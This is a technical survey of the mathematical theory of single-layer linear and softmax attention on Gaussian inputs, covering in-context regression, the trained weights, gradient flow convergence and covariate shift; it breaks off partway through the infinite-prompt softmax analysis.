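# Single-layer attention on Gaussian inputs: what the theory proves and what it leaves out

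## The attention layer, the Gaussian assumption and the tasks studied

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and outputs a new sequence of the same length. In a language model, each token stands for a word or a piece of one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, and nearly all current language models use it. The transformer's central operation is attention, which computes a weighted average over the whole sequence for each token, with weights that depend on the tokens.

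It is very hard to work out mathematically what a full transformer learns from text, because the network has many interacting layers and text has no simple statistical description. Much of the theory therefore studies a single attention layer whose input tokens are independent random vectors with a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Researchers can often write down the trained weights and the remaining error for this case. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare solvable settings of this kind to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics, simple cases that show which mechanisms to look for in realistic ones. They also concede that each current nonlinear model, including attention models, captures only a small part of the learning process.

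### Softmax attention

Take a prompt of $L$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_L$, each with $d$ coordinates, and a query token $z$, the one for which the layer has to produce an output. An attention head holds three matrices. The key matrix $K$ turns each prompt token into a key $Kz_i$, the query matrix $Q$ turns the query token into $Qz$, and the value matrix $V$ turns each prompt token into a value $Vz_i$. The dot product of $Kz_i$ and $Qz$ is the logit, a score for how much token $i$ matters to the query. Softmax attention exponentiates the logits, divides by their total, and averages the values with the resulting weights $a_i$:

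$$\mathrm{Attn}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i\,Vz_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(z_i^\top U z)}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}\exp(z_j^\top U z)},\qquad U=K^\top Q.$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. If a prompt has two tokens with logits 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Tripling the logits changes the weights to 0.998 and 0.002. A larger $U$ thus moves the head from averaging towards picking out one token.

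Keys and queries enter the formula only through the product $U$, the query-key matrix, since $(Kz_i)^\top(Qz)=z_i^\top K^\top Q z$. Most theoretical papers train $U$ directly, which is convenient but changes both the possible rank of $U$ and how training proceeds. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, the tokens have 512 coordinates while keys and queries have 64, so $U$ is a 512-by-512 matrix of rank at most 64. A freely trained $U$ can have any rank. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) builds $U$ from a single vector, which gives it rank one. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2025) show that the gradient for $Q$ is $K$ times the gradient for $U$. A small $K$ therefore slows the learning of $Q$, an effect that is absent when $U$ is a single parameter.

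The original design also divides each logit by the square root of the key dimension. Vaswani and colleagues justify this in a footnote. If the coordinates of a key and a query are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their dot product equals the number of coordinates, and large logits make the softmax gradients very small. The original paper therefore already modeled keys and queries as random vectors, but only as a heuristic. Theoretical papers mostly absorb the scaling factor into $U$.

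### Linear attention and several heads

Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalisation and uses the raw scores as weights:

$$\mathrm{LinAttn}(z)=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}(z_i^\top U z)\,Vz_i \;=\; V\Big(\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}z_iz_i^\top\Big)Uz.$$

The factor $1/L$ only keeps the output from growing with the length of the prompt, and some papers leave it out. In the form on the right, the prompt enters only through the matrix in brackets, which contains the average products of token coordinates. Two prompts with the same average products therefore get the same output, even if they differ in other ways. Unlike softmax weights, the weights here can be negative and need not add up to one. Doubling $U$ doubles every weight, whereas in softmax attention it would shift weight towards the highest-scoring token.

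A layer with several heads applies the same operation in each head, with separate matrices $U_h$ and $V_h$, and adds up the outputs. Vaswani and colleagues instead concatenate the outputs and multiply by another matrix, which gives the same sum if each $V_h$ includes the corresponding block of that matrix. They used eight heads because they reasoned that the averaging in a single head makes it harder to attend to different kinds of information at different positions.

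### Regression from examples in the prompt

Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, given a few French words with their English translations and one more French word, a model can supply the missing translation. Most of the theory concerns the simplest numerical version of in-context learning.

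For each prompt the experimenter draws a new vector $w$, the linear rule, and inputs $x_1,\dots,x_L$, and computes the labels $y_i=w^\top x_i$. Each token holds an input together with its label. The last token holds a new input $x_q$, with a zero where the label should be:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_L & x_q\\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_L & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Tokens now have $d+1$ coordinates, and the layer's prediction $\hat y$ is the last coordinate of its output for the query. Since $w$ changes with every prompt, the trained weights cannot store $w$ itself and must instead encode a procedure for recovering it from the examples.

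Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, set the version that many later papers follow, with $w\sim N(0,I)$ and $x_i\sim N(0,\Sigma)$. In linear attention only the last row of $V$ and the first $d$ columns of $U$ affect the prediction. Suppose that $V$ just reads off the label and that $A$ is the block of $U$ that compares inputs with inputs. Linear attention then predicts

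$$\hat y=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}y_i\,x_i^\top A\,x_q ,$$

a sum of the labels, each multiplied by a measure of how far its input resembles the query. A softmax head with the same matrices predicts a proper average of the labels, and so never goes above the largest label in the prompt or below the smallest.

### Where the setting came from

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced Gaussian prompts to the field in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on only random regression prompts, with $d=20$ and both inputs and rules drawn from $N(0,I)$. Least squares, the best possible method here, reaches zero error once it has 20 examples. The transformer's squared error, divided by $d$, was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. It could not have achieved this by memorizing rules from training, because even the best-fitting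 of the 32 million it had seen would have left an error of about 0.2. Researchers can generate unlimited prompts of this kind and compare a model's answers with the best possible ones, which helps to explain why the setting became popular.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent, or an update of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). To find out which algorithm trained models had learned, they compared the models' predictions with those of textbook methods. With noisy labels, the models followed ridge regression, and the penalty that fitted best was the noise variance divided by the variance of $w$. Ridge regression with this penalty is optimal when $w$ and the noise are both Gaussian, so the agreement depends on a Gaussian assumption about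 $w$, not only about the inputs.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a much shorter route, and it led to the single-layer theory. Start from the guess $w=0$ and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the average squared error over the examples. The new guess is $\frac{\eta}{L}\sum_i y_ix_i$, and its prediction for the query is $\frac{\eta}{L}\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_q$. This is exactly linear attention with $A=\eta I$. They then trained single linear-attention layers and found that the layers agreed closely with this construction, also on inputs from a wider range than in training. Softmax layers matched it less well. Zhang and colleagues describe these experiments as using Gaussian data, but von Oswald and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly between −1 and 1; only the rules were Gaussian.

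One plain gradient step works well only if the inputs vary equally in all directions. Zhang and colleagues point out that it otherwise predicts roughly $x_q^\top\Sigma w$ instead of the correct $x_q^\top w$. Their trained layer corrects for this with an $A$ close to a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$.

### Risk and gradient flow

To train the layer on $B$ prompts is to minimise the empirical risk, the average squared error over those prompts:

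$$\hat R(U,V)=\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{\tau=1}^{B}\big(\hat y_\tau-w_\tau^\top x_{q,\tau}\big)^2 .$$

As $B$ goes to infinity, with the prompt length $L$ still finite, this becomes the population risk $R$, an expectation over rules, examples and queries. The number of prompts, the prompt length and the dimension $d$ can each go to infinity separately or together, so "the limit" may mean different things in different papers. Zhang and colleagues study the population risk at finite $L$. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, keep the empirical risk, add a ridge penalty, and let the number of prompts grow in proportion to $d^2$ to find out how much training data the layer needs.

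Most convergence proofs replace gradient descent by gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla R(\theta),\qquad \theta=(U,V).$$

Step size and sampling noise then disappear from the problem. However, the prediction of linear attention contains the product of $V$ and $U$, so the risk is not jointly convex in them, and a proof is needed to show that the flow does not converge to a suboptimal point.

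Some papers study tasks other than regression. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) studies two tasks, classifying points from two clusters and removing noise from points from several clusters. In *Attention-based PCA*, the task is to reconstruct one token of the prompt from all the prompt's tokens. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026), the layer must decide whether a random string contains a particular symbol, and it must learn in training which symbol that is. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) uses next-symbol prediction in a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before.

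### What the Gaussian assumption contains

The phrase "Gaussian inputs" covers four properties, and a proof may need only one or two of them.

Independence means that the tokens of a prompt are drawn separately from the same distribution. A proof can then use the law of large numbers to replace sums over the prompt with expectations, so for long prompts the output depends only on the distribution of the tokens. In the regression task, the tokens are independent given $w$, which is the rule they share and the only thing to learn.

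Isotropy, meaning equal variance in every direction, lets researchers use symmetry to reduce whole matrices to a few numbers. Lu and colleagues use it to set to zero the part of $V$ that would carry inputs, as opposed to labels, into the prediction. That part is a single vector, and isotropic data have no preferred direction for it to point in. According to Boursier and Boyer, an earlier convergence proof for softmax regression needed isotropy to keep its weight matrices diagonal throughout training. The property applies only to the inputs $x_i$, because the label in the full token $(x_i,y_i)$ is correlated with the input, so the token is never isotropic for a given $w$. A Gaussian with equal variances looks the same after any rotation, but other distributions with equal variances may not. For example, rotating a uniform distribution on a cube can move the corners and so change the distribution.

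The mean and covariance of a Gaussian determine its whole distribution, and this is the property that makes exact formulas possible. The squared error of linear attention contains products of four input coordinates, and for centred Gaussian inputs and any symmetric matrix $B$ these reduce to the covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top B\,xx^\top\big]=2\Sigma B\Sigma+\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma)\,\Sigma .$$

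Softmax attention is easier to analyze on Gaussian inputs because a Gaussian density multiplied by an exponential is again Gaussian, up to a constant. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) completes the square to show that weights $\exp(a^\top x)$ shift the mean by exactly $\Sigma a$. This can fail for other distributions, even those with the same mean and variance. For example, a one-dimensional token that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has the mean and variance of a standard Gaussian, but its fourth moment is 1 instead of 3. Its average under weights $\exp(ax)$ is $\tanh a$, which never exceeds 1, while the Gaussian's is $a$.

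Finally, light tails make it possible to bound the error for prompts of finite length. The usual condition is that the tokens are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as under some Gaussian. With heavier tails, one enormous logit could dominate the sum, and the expected value of the exponential might not exist. Even with sub-Gaussian tokens, the exponentials of the logits can have heavy tails, so Boursier and Boyer treat the rare prompts with a huge exponential separately, using the fact that a weighted average of value vectors cannot be longer than the longest value vector in the prompt.

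Many papers keep only some of these properties. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025), for instance, keeps the regression task but assumes only that the inputs have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates after rescaling. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) takes each input from a fixed list of perpendicular unit vectors.

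| Work | Inputs | Independent tokens | Isotropic | Mean and covariance determine the distribution | Light tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | $N(0,I)$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lu and colleagues | $N(0,I/d)$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | $N(0,\Sigma)$ | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Boursier and Boyer | sub-Gaussian for the error bounds, $N(0,\Sigma)$ for regression | yes | no | for regression only | yes |
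| von Oswald and colleagues | uniform on a cube | yes | equal variances only | no | yes |
| *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* | sub-Gaussian | yes | no | no | yes |
| *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* | perpendicular unit vectors | yes | all vectors equally likely | no | yes |
| Gabet and colleagues | mixture of Gaussians | yes | no | no | yes |
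| Han and Ghoshdastidar | random symbols | yes | all symbols equally likely | no | yes |
| *Focus and Dilution* | Markov chain of symbols | no | no | no | yes |

Every work in the table assumes light-tailed inputs, and all but one assume independent tokens. Theorists have found it much easier to drop the Gaussian assumption than to let tokens depend on one another, as words in a text do.

### Parts of the transformer that the theory leaves out

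The theory also simplifies the network itself. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues has six layers. In each, attention is followed by a small feedforward network (an MLP, here with 2,048 hidden units) that processes each position separately. Both parts have a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output, followed by layer normalisation, which rescales the result. Positional encodings are added to the tokens before the first layer to represent word order. In the decoder, a mask stops each position from using later ones.

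Single-layer theory usually keeps little of the transformer besides the attention. It leaves out the MLP and the normalisation because they would make the prediction a more complicated function of $U$ and $V$. Zhang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues keep the residual connection, but in the regression prompt it only adds the zero from the masked label. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) includes the MLP but needs extra conditions, including some on the training step and the covariance of the attention output, which it lists as limitations.

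Without positional encodings and masking, the output does not depend on the order of the prompt. This property of the network is easy to confuse with independence, a property of the data, because both make order irrelevant. Han and Ghoshdastidar leave out positional encodings because their task is to determine whether a string contains a symbol, and the symbol's position does not affect the answer.

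Depth is the largest omission. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) identifies only two earlier studies of how multilayer softmax attention trains, and both trained the layers one at a time. It studies several layers together. The Gaussian assumption helps here too, because with very long prompts a softmax layer turns Gaussian tokens into Gaussian tokens, so the next layer can be treated as the same kind of problem.

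Removing layers also changes which algorithm the model most resembles. When Akyürek and colleagues varied the number of layers, one-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares. Garg and colleagues used a transformer with twelve layers.

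## Linear attention on regression prompts: the solution that training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues had found that trained linear-attention layers behave much like one step of gradient descent, but they had not proved that training must produce this behavior. In mid-2023, three groups worked out which weights are best for the Gaussian regression task. Zhang and colleagues went furthest on training, proving that gradient flow converges to particular weights and calculating the remaining error.

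### The best weights

Of the weights that matter for the prediction, the last row of $V$ holds $d$ entries that carry inputs into it and one entry, $c$, that carries labels. In the first $d$ columns of $U$ there is a $d\times d$ block $P$, which compares inputs with inputs, and one more row, which involves the labels. Zhang and colleagues start training with that extra row and the $d$ input entries of $V$ at zero. Both stay at zero, because their gradients contain only odd powers of $w$, which average out when $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. What remains is the product $A=cP$, and the prediction is

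$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}y_ix_i\Big)^{\!\top}A\,x_q=w^\top S A\,x_q,\qquad S=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}x_ix_i^\top .$$

The correct answer is $w^\top x_q$, so a perfect layer would need $SA=I$. But $S$, the sample covariance of the inputs, varies between prompts, while $A$ is fixed after training, so the best $A$ is a compromise over all prompts.

To find it, average the squared error over $w\sim N(0,I)$ and $x_q\sim N(0,\Sigma)$. The population risk becomes

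$$R(A)=\tfrac12\Big\{\mathrm{tr}\big(A^\top\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]\,A\,\Sigma\big)-2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma A\Sigma)+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\Big\}.$$

Everything here depends on the covariance alone, except $\mathbb{E}[S^2]$. Multiplying out $S^2$ gives $L^2$ products of two examples. In $L(L-1)$ of them the examples are different and independent, and each product contributes $\Sigma^2$ on average. In the other $L$ an example meets itself, and the average is the fourth moment $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top xx^\top]$. For a Gaussian this equals $2\Sigma^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\Sigma$, by the formula in the previous section. Therefore

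$$\mathbb{E}[S^2]=\frac{L-1}{L}\Sigma^2+\frac1L\big(2\Sigma^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\Sigma\big)=G\,\Sigma,\qquad G=\Big(1+\frac1L\Big)\Sigma+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{L}\,I .$$

Setting the derivative of $R$ to zero gives $G\Sigma A\Sigma=\Sigma^2$, and hence $A=G^{-1}$. The expected squared error that remains is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2G^{-1})$.

This calculation depends on the Gaussian distribution of the inputs only through its fourth moment. Inputs with a different fourth moment give a different matrix in place of $G$, and a later section derives that matrix.

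With very long prompts $G$ approaches $\Sigma$, and the layer undoes the covariance of the inputs exactly. With shorter prompts it also shrinks its answer. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda$, the layer uses on average a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{(1+1/L)\lambda+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/L}$$

of the true coefficient. Shrinking helps because each label mixes the contributions of all directions. When the layer estimates the coefficient for one direction, the other directions act as noise, and their total size is roughly $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/L$, the noise swamps the signal and the layer nearly ignores that direction.

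### An example in 20 dimensions

Suppose the inputs are isotropic, $\Sigma=I$, with $d=20$, and every training and test prompt has 40 examples. Then $G$ is the identity times $1+\frac{1}{40}+\frac{20}{40}=1.525$, so the trained layer takes one gradient step of size $1/1.525=0.656$.

The labels have variance 20, and the layer leaves 34% of it unexplained. About 12 percentage points come from shrinkage, since predictions are on average only 66% of the correct value. The other 23 or so come from the random difference between $S$ and $I$ in each prompt. A step of size 1 would avoid the shrinkage but increase the random part, raising the total unexplained variance to 52.5%.

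Least squares would make no error on these prompts, so they contain enough information for an exact prediction. The layer makes errors because it applies the same matrix to every prompt, whereas least squares inverts $S$ for each one. Longer prompts reduce the layer's error because $S$ then varies less between prompts. With 400 examples per prompt in training and testing, the step is 0.95 and the unexplained share falls to 5%.

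### Why gradient flow gets there

The risk is convex in $A$ but not in $c$ and $P$, which training adjusts separately. The weights $(c,P)$ and $(-c,-P)$ give the same predictions, but at their midpoint, where $c$ and $P$ are both zero, the layer always predicts zero. The gradient is also zero there, so the flow could in principle get stuck.

Zhang and colleagues rule this out for one family of starting points. They set $c=s$ and $P=s\,\Theta\Theta^\top$, where $s>0$ is the initial scale and $\Theta$ is any matrix with $\|\Theta\Theta^\top\|_F=1$ and $\Theta\Sigma\neq0$. (The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.) A suitably rescaled random matrix satisfies both conditions. The scale must also satisfy

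$$s^2\,\|G\|\,\sqrt d<2,$$

where $\|G\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$. In the 20-dimensional example this means $s<0.54$. From there the weights follow the equations

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=-c^2\,G\Sigma P\Sigma+c\,\Sigma^2,\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=-\mathrm{tr}\big(c\,G\Sigma P\Sigma P^\top-\Sigma^2P^\top\big).$$

The proof first shows that $c^2-\|P\|_F^2$ stays constant during training, because multiplying the first equation by $P^\top$ and taking the trace gives the same right-hand side as multiplying the second by $c$. Since $c^2-\|P\|_F^2$ starts at zero, $|c|=\|P\|_F$ throughout.

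Next comes the danger of reaching $c=0$. Leave out the constant $\frac12\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, so that the risk is exactly zero whenever $c=0$. The condition on $s$ makes the initial risk negative:

$$R(0)\le\frac{s^2}{2}\,\|\Sigma\Theta\|_F^2\,\big(\sqrt d\,s^2\|G\|-2\big)<0 .$$

Gradient flow never increases the risk, so $c$ never reaches zero. Since $c$ and $P$ have the same size, Zhang and colleagues can give a positive lower bound for $c$ that holds throughout training.

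This bound settles the question. The gradient with respect to $P$ is $c$ times the gradient with respect to $A$, and the risk is convex in $A$. With $c$ bounded away from zero, the gradient can be small only close to the minimum. In precise terms, there is a $\mu>0$ for which

$$\|\nabla R\|^2\ge\mu\,(R-R_{\min})$$

holds along the whole path. Such a bound is called a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, and it implies that $R-R_{\min}$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$. At the end $cP=G^{-1}$, and the equal sizes of $c$ and $P$ fix each of them. In the example $c$ converges to 1.71 and $P$ to 0.38 times the identity.

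The guaranteed speed $\mu$ is proportional to $s^2(2-\sqrt d\,s^2\|G\|)$, so it is low when the initial weights are very small. Zhang and colleagues leave other starting points, and stochastic gradient descent with finite steps, to future work. Their theorem also assumes unlimited training prompts and a query-key matrix trained as a single parameter, two assumptions that later sections drop.

### Training length and test length

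The layer can also answer prompts of a length $M$ that differs from the training length $L$. It still uses $G^{-1}$ with the old $L$, but now averages over $M$ examples. For isotropic inputs the exact formula of Zhang and colleagues, averaged over $w$, simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{\text{label variance}}=\frac{\dfrac{d+1}{M}+\dfrac{(d+1)^2}{L^2}}{\Big(1+\dfrac{d+1}{L}\Big)^2}.$$

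With $d=20$ it gives these values:

| | $M=40$ | $M=400$ | $M\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L=40$ | 34% | 14% | 12% |
| $L=400$ | 48% | 5.0% | 0.25% |
| $L\to\infty$ | 52.5% | 5.3% | 0 |

Averaging over the $M$ independent examples in the test prompt gives a variance proportional to $1/M$. Short training prompts add a systematic error, because $G^{-1}$ differs from $\Sigma^{-1}$ by an amount of order $1/L$. This contributes a term of order $1/L^2$ to the squared error, so the total is $O(1/M+1/L^2)$. Lengthening the test prompt shrinks only the first term, which is why the error in the first row does not fall below 12%.

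For a given test length, the best training length is that same length, so the rate does not mean that training on the longest prompts available is best. In the first column, the error rises as the training prompts get longer. In prompts of 400 examples, $S$ is close to $\Sigma$, so a layer trained on them learns to shrink its answer very little, which is too little for a test prompt with only 40 examples.

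For anisotropic inputs Zhang and colleagues derive the upper bound

$$\frac{(d+1)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{M}+\frac{(1+2d+d^2\kappa)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{L^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ divided by the smallest. They take this to suggest that a more uneven covariance makes the error larger. The exact formula is less clear-cut. Suppose that ten directions have variance 1.9 and ten have variance 0.1, so that the total is still 20. With $L=400$ and endless test prompts the error is 0.63% of the label variance, compared with 0.25% in the isotropic case. But with $L=M=400$ it is 4.3%, slightly below the isotropic 5.0%. In fact, whenever $L=M$ and the total variance is fixed, the isotropic case has the largest error, since the layer loses little by ignoring weak directions.

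The same analysis covers test labels that are not a linear function of the inputs, including noisy labels. As long as the inputs are still $N(0,\Sigma)$ and the examples are independent, the expected error is that of the best linear predictor plus a term of order $1/M$ and a term of order $1/L^2$. When the labels do follow a linear rule $w$, it need not be drawn from $N(0,I)$, since the layer recovers any fixed $w$ when prompts are long.

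### Noisy labels, other rules and nonlinear functions

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, derive the isotropic result differently. They add Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels and ask which weights minimise the population risk, without setting any entry to zero in advance. They first rewrite the risk as a constant plus the expected squared distance between the rule the layer effectively applies and $\hat w$, the optimal ridge regression solution. The layer cannot reproduce $\hat w$ because that would require inverting a matrix built from the prompt.

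The second step of the proof replaces $\hat w$ in that distance with a single gradient step, $\eta g$, where $g=\sum_i y_ix_i$, and shows that this changes the risk only by a constant. The layer can produce a gradient step exactly, so every global minimum does so. The replacement works because rotating all the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged. $\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ and $\mathbb{E}[g\hat w^\top]$ must therefore both be multiples of the identity, and a suitable $\eta$ makes $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ equal to $\mathbb{E}[g\hat w^\top]$. The argument needs a fourth-moment formula only to calculate the step size, not to identify the algorithm.

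Mahankali and colleagues give $\eta$ as a ratio of two expectations. For Gaussian inputs it works out to

$$\eta=\frac{1}{L+d+1+\sigma^2}.$$

They leave out the factor $1/L$, so we multiply their $\eta$ by $L$ for comparison. Without noise, the example gives a step of $40/61=0.656$, as before. Noise as strong as the signal, $\sigma^2=20$, lowers it to 0.49. Label noise therefore has the same effect as extra variance from other directions.

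For anisotropic inputs, Mahankali and colleagues draw the rule from $N(0,\Sigma^{-1})$ instead of $N(0,I)$. A change of variables then makes the task isotropic, and the best $A$ is an exact multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Zhang and colleagues, who draw the rule from $N(0,I)$, got $G^{-1}$, which is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$ only if $\Sigma$ is isotropic. Directions with little input variance contribute less to the labels when $w\sim N(0,I)$, but they have large coefficients when $w\sim N(0,\Sigma^{-1})$, so every direction then contributes equally and there is no reason to shrink one more than another. The learned solution therefore depends on the distribution of the rules as well as that of the inputs.

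Mahankali and colleagues also train on nonlinear functions of isotropic inputs. Each prompt has labels $f(x_i)$ plus noise, with $f$ drawn from a family that has no preferred direction and in which $f$ and $-f$ are equally likely. Neural networks with random Gaussian weights in their first and last layers are one such family. The best layer still performs one gradient step of linear regression, and only the step size can change. They conclude that the distribution of the labels influences the learned algorithm less than the distribution of the inputs does.

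That conclusion depends heavily on the symmetry of the function family. If the prompts' rules have something in common, the layer may be unable to use it. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) studies linear rules drawn from a Gaussian with a nonzero mean, so all tasks share a component. In this setting, linear attention alone has an error that no choice of weights removes. Everything it outputs passes through averages over the prompt, so it cannot just add the shared component to each answer. Adding a linear MLP reduces the error.

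### Preconditioned gradient descent and more layers

Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix instead of a single number, which allows larger steps in directions where the inputs vary little. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that one such step is a global minimum of the risk for $x_i\sim N(0,\Sigma)$ and $w\sim N(0,I)$. Their preconditioner is the same $G^{-1}$. They read the term $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/L$ as a regulariser that strengthens when there are fewer examples or the inputs vary more. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they do not show that training reaches this minimum.

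They also cover multiple layers. If each layer of linear attention changes only the tokens' label entries, a stack of layers performs one preconditioned gradient step per layer. For $w\sim N(0,\Sigma^{-1})$, preconditioners proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ in every layer essentially form a critical point of the risk. The proof shows that such weights can have arbitrarily small gradients, but not that any have a gradient of exactly zero. A critical point need not be a minimum, and Ahn and colleagues prove that the risk can have several.

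They therefore checked the result by training a three-layer model with $d=5$, 20 examples per prompt and a covariance with eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. They repeated the run five times with different random orientations of the covariance. The loss fell almost to zero, whereas a single layer would leave 23% of the label variance unexplained on this task. All three learned preconditioners came close to multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$. In a second experiment, they also let each layer transform the inputs. After training, the conditioning of the inputs improved from layer to layer, as in GD++, an algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues had seen emerge in training.

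Ahn and colleagues also replaced the raw scores with their positive parts, a nonlinearity called ReLU. For isotropic inputs, and with the last row of $U$ set to zero, the best $A$ is still a multiple of the identity:

$$A=\frac{1}{\frac12\cdot\frac{L-1}{L}+\frac{d+2}{L}}\,I .$$

In the 20-dimensional example, the factor is 0.96 instead of 0.656. But the layer discards every example with a negative score, about half of them, though these are as informative as the rest. Its unexplained share is 52%, compared with 34% for linear attention. So two layers can have nearly the same optimal weights but quite different errors.

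### When the test inputs have a different covariance

The fixed matrix $A$ becomes a serious weakness when test inputs are distributed differently from training inputs, a situation known as covariate shift. Suppose that training prompts were long and had covariance $\Sigma$, while test prompts are long and have covariance $\Sigma'$. The layer then predicts

$$\hat y\approx x_q^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'w .$$

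If the test inputs have twice the standard deviation, $\Sigma'=4\Sigma$ and every prediction is about four times too large. The squared error is nine times the label variance, so predicting zero every time would be far better. If the inputs have half the standard deviation, predictions are a quarter of what they should be. Least squares avoids this because it adapts to the scale of the inputs in each prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that the larger transformers of Garg and colleagues also failed on rescaled inputs, even though they closely matched least squares on ordinary prompts.

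A change in the query alone does much less harm when the test prompt is long and its examples come from the training distribution, because the layer has in effect recovered $w$ and can apply it to any query. With a short prompt, the query may be perpendicular to all the examples, in which case the prediction is exactly zero if the inputs are isotropic.

### Training on varied covariances

The obvious remedy is to vary the covariance during training. Zhang and colleagues drew a new diagonal covariance matrix $\Sigma_\tau$ for every prompt, with independent positive entries. They proved that gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, now with

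$$A=\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_\tau^2]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[G_\tau\Sigma_\tau^2]\big)^{-1},$$

where $G_\tau$ is the matrix $G$ for that prompt's covariance.

The remedy works only in part, because no single matrix can invert a covariance that changes from prompt to prompt. If the entries come from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and all prompts are very long, then $A=\frac13I$, and the average prediction is a third of the correct value. In a direction with variance $\lambda$, the layer uses $\lambda/3$ of the true coefficient, which is right only if $\lambda=3$. A third of the label variance remains unexplained, however long the prompts are. This is still much better than a layer trained on $\Sigma=I$, whose error on the same prompts would be three times the label variance.

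Zhang and colleagues then trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, using 12 layers and 8 heads, from scratch on regression prompts with $d=20$ and 40, 70 or 100 examples. They trained some models only on $\Sigma=I$ and others on random diagonal covariances with exponentially distributed entries. At test time, they multiplied such random covariances by 1, 4 or 9.

The models trained on $\Sigma=I$ handled random covariances at the original scale, where the single linear layer fails badly, but not at four or nine times the variance. Training on random covariances made them more robust at the higher scales, though they still did not match least squares at nine times the variance. The larger transformer evidently learned something more adaptive than one fixed matrix. The experiment does not isolate which component was responsible, because the transformer differs from the single layer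 in having softmax, MLPs and more layers, and in taking inputs and labels as separate tokens.

Unlike the linear layer, the larger models also had sharply higher error when a test prompt was longer than the training prompts, whether the covariances were fixed or random. Zhang and colleagues suspect the positional encodings, which GPT-2 learns separately for each position. Training never updates the encodings for positions beyond the training length, so they keep their random initial values.

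## Softmax attention on long Gaussian prompts: why it becomes linear

Real transformers mostly use softmax attention, which the results on linear attention don't cover. But on Gaussian prompts whose tokens have mean zero, softmax and linear attention approach the same function as the prompt gets longer. Boursier and Boyer use this to extend the training result of Zhang and colleagues to softmax. The prompts may have to be very long, though, because the required length grows exponentially with the variance of the logits.

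### The infinite-prompt limit

Divide the numerator and the denominator of the softmax formula by $L$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(z)=V\,\frac{\frac1L\sum_i z_i\,e^{z_i^\top Uz}}{\frac1L\sum_i e^{z_i^\top Uz}}\;\longrightarrow\;V\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[z'e^{z'^\top Uz}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{z'^\top Uz}\big]} .$$

Both are now averages over the prompt, so by the law of large numbers they converge to expectations over a random token $z'$. The limit has a compact form in terms of the log moment generating function of the tokens,

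$$\Lambda(u)=\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{u^\top z'}\big].$$

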